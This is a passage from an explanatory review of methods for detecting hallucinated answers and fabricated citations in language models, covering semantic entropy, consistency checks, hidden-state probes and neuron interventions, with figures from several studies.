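The conversations have to be separate because what a model has already written influences what it writes next. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave GPT-5-nano a tool for checking its own web links. The model kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. This result doesn't show whether GPT-5-nano would invent the same links again in a new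 conversation.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

Semantic entropy turns the variation between answers into a number. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
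3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate H = −Σ p log p, where p is a group's total and the sum runs over all the groups.

Another language model usually does the grouping. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, which received the question and two answers and judged whether one answer entailed the other. They included the question because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

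If a service doesn't report probabilities, p can simply be the share of the answers that fall in a group. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a little-known researcher's birthday and gets 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice and 9 March once. Then:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Other sets of ten answers give these values:

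| Groups among ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| All ten the same, right or wrong | 0 |

*HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the largest possible value, so scores run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the birthday example scores 1.28/2.30, or about 0.56.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If ten answers all name Paris but each is worded differently, treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning gives 0.

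The grouping can still go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put them in different groups and the model looked uncertain. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which answers such as "golf" and "A good golf player" can raise the score even when the intended answer is the same.

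Looser grouping has the opposite risk of putting answers with different meanings together. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compares detectors across languages and groups answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers representing their meaning) have a similarity above 0.75. This works without an entailment model for each language. But the two answers about sotorasib, G12C and G12D, differ by a single letter and could easily be grouped together. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that embeddings are poor at catching small errors when a detector uses them to compare answers with source documents. On HaluEval, where most of ChatGPT's errors were subtle, the false-alarm rate was 100%. As a compromise, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* replaces the strict groups with soft ones.

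### How well it finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 questions from each of five collections covering trivia, Wikipedia, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They left out the background passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

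For each question, the team drew one answer with very little randomness and had GPT-4 judge it against a reference answer. They then drew ten more answers with greater randomness and calculated the entropy from those. The table shows how well four methods separated wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

| Method | What the score is based on | AUROC |
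|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its answer and the alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the version that only counts answers did about as well. P(True) seemed to improve in larger models, so the gap between it and semantic entropy might be smaller in today's models.

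These figures come from comparing answers to different questions, because all answers to the same question get the same score. If a model answers G12C six times and G12D four times, the entropy is 0.67, whichever answer a user received. Semantic entropy therefore identifies questions on which a model is unreliable, but it doesn't show which answer is false.

Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers in the test also include consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to catch. But someone relying on a model's answers needs to avoid both kinds of error, so for them the figure needs no upward adjustment.

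Semantic entropy doesn't always beat simpler methods. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well various signals predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can solve. They scored each signal by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75. The usual self-consistency check, which measures how many of the answers agree, scored 0.78. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with a fifth of the sampling. Grouping by meaning probably adds little when the answers are numbers. Mathematical mistakes also often come from faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact, so the result may not apply to references or birthdays.

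In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to computer code. They found that a detector's performance depends on the task and the model, and that gathering the evidence, such as extra answers, often takes most of the computation. This is one reason researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states instead.

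### Asking who wrote the paper

Repeated answers are informative only if the question has one right answer. Someone who asks ten times for a paper on event cameras might receive ten different real papers. The semantic entropy would be 2.30, the same as for ten different invented papers.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, avoided this by fixing the title and asking who wrote it. They had each of six models supply 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if an exact-match web search found nothing. By this test, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%. The team then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each of its own titles, and had it estimate how much the three lists of names overlapped.

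The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions rather than leading ones. In the paper's example, a model confirms each time that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked for the authors, it names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about a paper's authors separated real titles from invented ones better than asking whether the paper existed. For GPT-4, the two approaches did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the author question and 0.887 for the best direct question. Combining the two approaches worked best for all the models, but none of the methods was effective on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

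The author question fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". Because this confabulation is stable, the check would pass the invented book as genuine.

A real paper can also fail the check if the model hasn't learned its authors. This could be common, since the nine models Chen and colleagues tested got authors wrong more often than any other descriptive field. An editor could ask any chatbot who wrote the paper in a suspicious reference, but Agrawal and colleagues only tested models on titles the models had produced themselves.

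### Repeating the whole request

Naser used a simpler check, making the same request three times and seeing which references recurred. The matching software confirmed 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one run, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two.

Keeping only references that appear in at least two of three runs removes many inventions, but it also favours famous papers. If a model has a 10% chance of including a particular invented reference in each run, that reference will appear in at least two runs only about 3% of the time. A well-known paper with an 80% chance per run will do so about 90% of the time. However, a real but obscure paper with a 10% chance per run will be removed as often as the invented one.

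Part of the gap may also come from how the references were labelled. Most of the references that Naser's software failed to confirm were probably real papers with slightly wrong details. If a model words a subtitle differently each time, the reference can look like a one-off and also fail to match the database. One-off references are therefore probably real more often than the 28.6% suggests. The labelling matters less for the practical advice, because a reference that the model repeats is still much more likely to be confirmed.

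### Longer texts

Two accurate biographies of the same person can have few sentences in common if one covers family and the other covers work. A consistency check on a longer text therefore has to compare individual statements.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages for 238 entries, mostly about people, and then write 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT was then asked whether each of these versions supported each sentence of the original passage. The more versions that failed to support a sentence, the higher its suspicion score. This method scores each statement rather than the question as a whole. If the original says that someone was born in York and nine other versions say Leeds, the original statement gets a high suspicion score, even though semantic entropy would be low for the whole set.

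People labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged sentences that contain errors as the detector flags more sentences. Random flagging scores 73 out of 100 here, because that is the percentage of sentences with errors.

| Method | Any error | Serious errors in partly accurate passages |
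|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average word probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Least likely word in the sentence | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Comparison with the real Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The right-hand column is closer to the problem an editor faces, because a few inventions among true statements are harder to spot than an entirely invented passage. In that column, SelfCheckGPT did clearly better than the word probabilities, but checking against Wikipedia did better still.

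Checking every sentence against 20 versions took about 38,000 comparisons. Rankings of whole passages were nearly as good with four versions, correlating with human ratings at 0.76 instead of 0.78. A variant that needs even less computation uses the word in each sentence that is rarest across all the versions, and it scored 85.6 for errors of any kind. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this approach by counting close synonyms together.

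Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to longer texts by turning each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They calculated the entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.

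This method separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, or using a version of P(True). It required 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total for 21 short biographies. Most of its errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4 had the preceding text in its prompt when it answered the questions. If a biography has already given someone the wrong profession, the model may fairly consistently invent an employer and an award that suit that profession.

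In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found evidence of this effect in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that immediately followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims (10,900 compared with 2,858), though the ratio was about six to one in the smallest model and about two to one in the largest. The comparison covers only unsupported claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a text, a detector that adjusted for a claim's position might lose less than these figures suggest.

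### Asking a different model

A fabrication that one model repeats may not appear in another's output. Naser also compared references across the ten models, and agreement between them was a strong sign that a paper was real. The software confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two models gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. The doubts about the labels and the bias towards famous papers apply here too.

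Agreement between models is less convincing when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either produced, while most pairs shared between 15% and 25%. Models from the same developer have probably learned from much the same text, so a second one adds less independent evidence.

Naser argues that separate models are unlikely to invent the same reference, because nothing in their training text would lead them to it. That may be true of most titles, which are long and can go wrong in many ways. But it isn't true of all inventions, since five models produced some of the same nonexistent package names. Models could also share an error that starts from a famous work. Several might well credit Hillier and Lieberman with the nonexistent operations research book, because their real one is so well known.

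In Naser's data, about 4% of the titles that three or more models gave had no confirmed match. These could be shared inventions or real papers that the software missed, so the figures don't show how often models invent the same reference.

### When the answer stays the same

A confabulation that the model repeats in every sample has a semantic entropy of 0, like a fact that the model has learned perfectly. Less consistent errors can also go undetected. If a model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 60% of tests.

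Kim and colleagues measured how often seven uncertainty-based detectors, only some of which compare repeated answers, miss errors that persist through every rewording. Overall, the detectors missed 34% of these errors, about the same as the 36% they missed among errors that some rewording corrected. But they missed 50% of the persistent errors that remained after the team excluded questions on which the model admitted doubt when the instructions allowed it to.

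The detectors gave their highest average scores to the questions the team had set aside, so much of their apparent success came from cases where the model would have expressed doubt if allowed to. The 50% figure is rough, because the seven detectors differed widely and few errors remained.

Post-training could make stable errors more common. If it teaches a model to favour one good answer, it may also concentrate probability on one answer when the model lacks the fact. It doesn't remove all variation, since semantic entropy worked on six models that had all been through post-training. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare these models with their base versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much variation post-training had removed.

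Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, has a similar effect. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which gives about 94% and 6%. The entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22, although the model hasn't changed. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method wasn't particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Even so, a user who can't control the temperature could mistake the consistency produced by a low setting for reliable knowledge.

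A researcher with access to the model's weights can look for signs of fabrication that don't depend on the answer changing. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* uses gradients, which measure how much a model's outputs change when its internal numbers change slightly. In the paper's examples of errors that the model repeats confidently, the gradients are 6 to 18 times as large.

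## Reading the model's internal states

Gradients take extra computation for every answer. A probe needs less because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway while it writes. It can also score a single answer without repeating the question, so it may detect a confabulation that the model gives every time.

### How a probe is built

To build a probe, researchers label a few thousand statements or answers true or false and save each one's hidden state at one token and one layer. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, this is typically a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

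p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is false. For example, p is 0.88 when w·h + b is 2, and 0.27 when it is −1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for most of the false texts and low for most of the true ones.

A probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can partly memorise them, which is another reason to test it on new topics. Picking the best of 32 layers by test score also makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the top score will be partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate set of examples. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, tried three token positions and two places within each layer, and its main trends held in all of them.

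### Short statements, true and false

The usual starting point for this research is the probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The probe was a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they took true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34.

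They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples to judge the statements itself gave only about 54%. To see how much the probe was memorising, they also trained it on shuffled labels. It fitted 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so most of what it learned was a real pattern.

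The probe did less well on sentences that OPT had generated. Azaria and Mitchell had the model continue from true statements and checked the 245 factual sentences it produced. The best AUROC was 0.76. Accuracy was only 64%, because the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true when about half were. Raising the threshold increased accuracy to 71%.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, coming within half a percentage point of both best averages. However, they object to the statements used in the experiment. One false statement is that a zebra flies to get around. A model could easily represent such a sentence as odd without representing falsehood in general. Most of the statements also follow fixed templates, and some may concern facts that the model never learned.

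Servedio and colleagues built harder tests, using false statements to which the model assigned a high probability and its own answers to quiz questions. The earlier findings held up only in part, and errors in the model's own statements remained difficult to detect. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for confabulations, which are plausible by nature.

### The signal is strongest at the answer

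In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of a response, when the model may be writing about something else. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets, and located the words that contained the answer. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct.

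| Source of the score | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Lowest word probability in the answer, without a probe | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The signal was already strong before the model wrote anything. It weakened as the response began, peaked at the answer, and rose again slightly towards the end.

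A probe trained on one dataset usually had an AUROC above 0.5 on the others, but the probabilities of the answer words, which need no training, usually did about as well. The transfer may therefore not show that models have a general representation of truth. Orgad and colleagues also scored the probes generously, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative. A user who didn't know the signal was reversed would flag the wrong answers. Transfer worked better between tasks that required similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions.

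A probe can distinguish between different answers to the same question, which semantic entropy cannot do. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on trivia, mathematics and a test of pronouns. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions that the model answered mostly wrongly but occasionally correctly, and the probe could often pick out the correct answer.

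Consistent errors were harder to recognise. Orgad and colleagues classed a question as consistently wrong if the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of 30 attempts, a much looser standard than Tan and colleagues' sixteen identical answers. A probe trained to separate these questions from all others reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers. Stable confabulations therefore seem to have less distinctive internal states. The figures don't show how many would be mistaken for correct answers, though, because the comparison group included other kinds of error as well as right answers.

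### Predicting the spread from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed the probe's target to semantic entropy. They drew ten answers to each question, calculated their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict that label from the hidden states of a single answer. This probe can be trained without knowing the right answers, and it doesn't need repeated answers once trained.

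The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well when they used only the hidden state at the end of the question.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions came from familiar datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A probe trained on correctness might learn that the model does badly on a certain subject, which doesn't help with questions about other subjects. Drawing ten answers and measuring the entropy directly still worked better than either kind of probe.

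On BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B did suspiciously well, even in the early layers. Many of the questions require a yes or a no, which leaves little room for different meanings, so the probe could score well by detecting the type of question.

To check for such shortcuts, the team added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the type of question. An irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control, since a longer prompt might lower the estimates by itself.

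Even a perfect probe of this kind should miss stable confabulations, as semantic entropy does, because it only learns to predict whether answers vary.

### Flagging names and dates during writing

Most of these experiments use short answers to single questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to mark the invented details in a long text as the model writes it. They prompted models for detailed answers on many topics, including biographies, court cases and scholarly references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it supported or unsupported.

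The probe scores every token, and each detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token. This suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", in which only the last digits may be wrong. Training gradually shifts the emphasis from all the tokens in a phrase to the highest-scoring one.

They also tried adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained together with the probe. Adapters improve detection but change the model slightly, so they added a penalty for altering its output. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on general factual prompts. The right-hand column gives the share of unsupported details each method caught when its threshold was set to flag a tenth of the supported ones.

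| Method | AUROC | Unsupported details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long texts | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

Both probes did about as well on medical prompts left out of their training, but the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.60. On long texts, a probe trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long texts. Training on long texts and testing on short trivia answers worked much better.

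Errors in the labels limit the precision of these scores. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. When the team inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The team also counted a detail as fabricated when the search found too little information to decide. Some real but obscure people and papers will therefore carry the "fabricated" label, and the probe may have learned partly to detect obscurity.

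The method also has a gap for citations that attach a real author to someone else's real title. The probe mainly targets invented names and dates, and no single detail in such a citation is invented, although the labelling system sometimes marked a longer phrase in these cases.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On the short questions of SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The team considers the probes too unreliable for practical use.

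### Probes for invented citations

Two studies from 2026 apply probes to citations. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field of a reference, using Qwen2.5-32B, the model whose complete references were most accurate in their comparison. They wrapped each field in markers, passed the finished reference back through the model, and saved the hidden states of each field's tokens. They trained the probes on references from four fifths of the topics and tested them on the rest, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

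When tested on the field they were trained on, the probes separated wrong entries from right ones with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On other fields, the AUROCs dropped to between 0.46 and 0.59. A probe that detects wrong authors is thus almost useless for detecting wrong titles, even in the same reference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately. But probes carried over between fields noticeably better in Mistral Small 24B, so the separation may be partly a peculiarity of Qwen.

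The results by layer raise some doubt about what the probes detect. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.83, and got worse in later layers. At layer 2 the model has done very little to connect the year with the rest of the reference, so the probe may largely be responding to the digits. If the model makes more mistakes with recent papers, as the models in Naser's study did, a probe could score well by flagging references with recent years. The author probe also scored at least 0.89 at every layer, although it improved to 0.935 at layer 46. A classifier given only the text of each field would show how much of the probes' accuracy depends on hidden states.

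Splitting the data by topic could also let information leak from the training set into the test set. A famous paper on neural networks can appear under several of the 50 topics, so a probe could learn to recognise that paper's authors in training and then be tested on the same authors.

Naboulsi tested whether a general probe for truth would also detect invented citations. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 4,026 true and false statements from TruthfulQA and SciQ, using hidden states from Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model. It separated true from false statements in new examples of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.947. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations that the model had produced, about half of them fabricated, using the average of the hidden states over each citation's tokens.

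The probe's AUROC on citations was 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 can't be distinguished from no signal. The AUROC didn't exceed 0.528 at any layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failure.

A probe trained on citations did far better, reaching 0.886. Naboulsi trained it on about half of the citations and tested it on the rest, keeping all citations from any one question on the same side of the split.

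Such a probe might detect hard questions, on which a model invents more. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the base model cited anything when answering the same question under four different prompts. A probe trained to predict this measure separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.522. On questions about obscure or nonexistent sources, the citation probe still reached 0.895, compared with 0.530 for the difficulty probe.

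This rules out one simple version of the difficulty explanation. However, the measure has only five possible values, and the base model cited a source in about a fifth of its answers, so many questions probably got the lowest value. The measure also reflects how readily the model cites, which isn't quite the same as how hard the sources are to recall. The probe could also have used other differences, for example by recognising well-known works that the model cited for several questions.

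The experiment was also limited in scale. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model but had to use the 8B one instead, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to fit them on the available hardware. The hidden states therefore come from a compressed copy of the model that wrote the citations. The result has not been tested on the larger model.

### What a probe may be detecting

A successful probe could be detecting that the model represents a claim as false, that it recalled the relevant facts weakly, or that false answers in the data share some incidental feature. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different results.

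Timing helps to separate them. At the end of a question, the model hasn't yet made a claim that could be false. Yet at that point Orgad and colleagues' probe already had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia, and Kossen and colleagues could predict the spread of the answers. That part of the signal must concern the question or the model's ability to answer it. Weak recall is a natural explanation, and it fits the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

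The improvement at the answer itself could mean that the model's internal states reflect a mistake once it has written one. Azaria and Mitchell explain how this might happen. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", the sentence is hard to finish truthfully, because Pluto is no longer classed as a planet. GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest. The model might have learned enough to represent the finished sentence as false, even though it chose each word as a likely continuation.

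This explanation works for facts that the model has learned. It is less convincing for an invented reference, because the training text is unlikely to contain a statement that the paper doesn't exist. At most, the model lacks associations between the title, the authors and the venue. If its hidden states reflect that lack, the probe is detecting weak recall.

Naboulsi's probe failed to transfer between quiz statements and citations, which is also evidence against a single representation of falsehood that covers both. This evidence is limited, because the two kinds of text differ in length, format and position within an answer, and any of these differences could make a linear probe fail. Naboulsi likewise treats the result as a failure to transfer, not as evidence that the model has no such signal.

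Weak recall also doesn't easily explain why Chen and colleagues' probes didn't work across fields in Qwen. They should have worked if one general state of weak recall accounted for the errors in every field. The model may represent weak recall of a name differently from weak recall of a year, or the probes may have picked up different incidental features, such as unusual surnames in one field and recent years in another.

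Some evidence suggests that the signal doesn't depend on the model having written the text. Obeso and colleagues used probes with adapters on one model to check text written by another, and AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the model checked its own text. The checking model never tried to recall the facts to write the answer, so its hidden states can't contain a trace of that attempt. They may instead reflect how well the text matches what the checking model has learned. Larger models were better checkers, which fits this explanation, but their adapters also had more weights to train.

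A probe can appear to detect a representation of truth when it is detecting incidental features, and changing the test can reveal this. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on statements and altered versions of them, and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A probe that works only on text resembling its training data could still be useful to a developer who monitors one kind of output, but it would be poor evidence of what the model has learned in general.

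### Why decoding is not the same as knowing

Some descriptions of this research claim much more than the experiments support. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents Azaria and Mitchell's probe as evidence that models have a form of self-awareness, and expands its name, SAPLMA, as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations". The original name is far more modest: "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". But Azaria and Mitchell encouraged the stronger reading with their title and their suggestion that a model might "know" when it has just written something false.

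A probe is trained on labels that researchers supply, so it shows that someone with those labels can find a pattern in the hidden states that is associated with wrong answers. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose anaemia from a blood sample even if the patient doesn't know they have it. Information can be present in a model's hidden states without affecting anything the model does.

For "know" to be a useful description, the information should at least influence the model's behaviour, for example by making it decline to answer, express doubt or correct itself. A probe trained on OPT's hidden states classified the true-or-false statements with 71% accuracy, whereas OPT's own judgements were right only about 54% of the time. This could mean that the model knew more than it showed, but it is at least as reasonable to say that the probe learned from its training to make a distinction the model couldn't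 make.

### Suppressing individual neurons

Researchers can test whether internal activity matters by changing it and observing the output. Chen and colleagues did this with neurons, the individual units inside each layer. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million of the kind they studied. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its part of the layer, then looked for neurons that contributed more when a field was wrong. They repeated the search on 20 random subsets of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the searches. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field.

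They then switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four while the model wrote new references. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field when the team changed that field's neurons.

| Field | Unchanged model | Neurons off | Random neurons off | Neurons multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
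| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching the neurons off raised the accuracy of titles and authors by about six percentage points each. Accuracy hardly changed for DOIs and fell for years and venues. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so six points is about six references, a difference that could easily be chance.

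Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons, in which the results look better for four of the five fields. But that comparison depends on a control in which switching off a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the accuracy of titles by 16 points, when it should have done very little. Until someone explains that drop, the comparison with the unchanged model is safer.

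The neurons also don't seem specific to their reference fields. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Switching off the author neurons lowered title accuracy from 76.3% to 69.1%.

Multiplying the neurons' activity had much larger effects, and every field got worse when its own neurons were amplified. But amplifying the title neurons also left the model with no correct author lists and only 2.4% of DOIs correct. Nearly all the output still had the correct format, so the model hadn't broken down completely, but this looks more like general damage than a targeted increase in invention. The control only switched random neurons off, so it doesn't show what amplifying them would have done.

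Even a clean result would not establish what the neurons represent. Suppose some of them promote common surnames whenever the model writes an author list. Switching them off could reduce invented authors, even though the neurons carry no information about whether a reference is real. An intervention can show that a neuron contributes to errors, which a probe can't. To show that the model represents its fabrications as fabrications, researchers would need to find activity that tracks them across different kinds of claim. They would also need to show that changing this activity makes the model decline or express doubt only when it lacks the facts.

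## Comparing the signals, and the flaws in the tests

Expressed doubt, repeated answers and hidden states might each reveal errors that the others miss. Most experiments can't show this, because they count all wrong answers together and give each detector a single score. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors first, then checked which ones each kind of detector caught.

### Which detector catches which error

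One study sorted two models' errors into three groups, using up to 30 rewordings of questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA: correctable (some attempt gave the right answer), admitted doubt (no attempt was right, but the model expressed doubt at least once) and persistent (all the rest). It then tested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions.

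Seven of the methods rely on uncertainty. Those that look for doubt in the wording did best on the admitted-doubt group and worst on persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Those that read internal states caught more of the persistent errors than any other kind of method did, and caught more of them than of the correctable errors. Methods that compare several answers were best at fixing correctable errors.

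This pattern makes sense, but it comes from very few methods. Only two use verbal doubt, the group that did worst on persistent errors. One of them, UQ Heads, also counts as an internal-state method, and that group did best.

The kinds of error differed more clearly in how often the methods could fix them. An uncertainty-based method corrected about 30% of the correctable errors it had flagged, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

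Once the instructions allowed the answer "I don't know", the seven detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points between detectors. This miss rate alone doesn't show how accurate the detectors are, because one that flagged every answer would miss no errors, and the study doesn't report how many correct answers they flagged by mistake.

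Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector scores the admitted-doubt group highest, because an answer that admits doubt isn't a hallucination. But this group made up 32% of the wrongly answered questions when the instructions invited doubt, and only 2% when they didn't. A user who hasn't invited doubt may therefore get a confident falsehood in response to the same questions, and would benefit from a warning.

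"Correctable" is also too hopeful a term. For half of the correctable errors, Llama gave the right answer in at most 13% of the rewordings. At a rate of 13%, someone who asked the question in five wordings would have about an even chance of never seeing the right answer.

### Trivia and popular misconceptions

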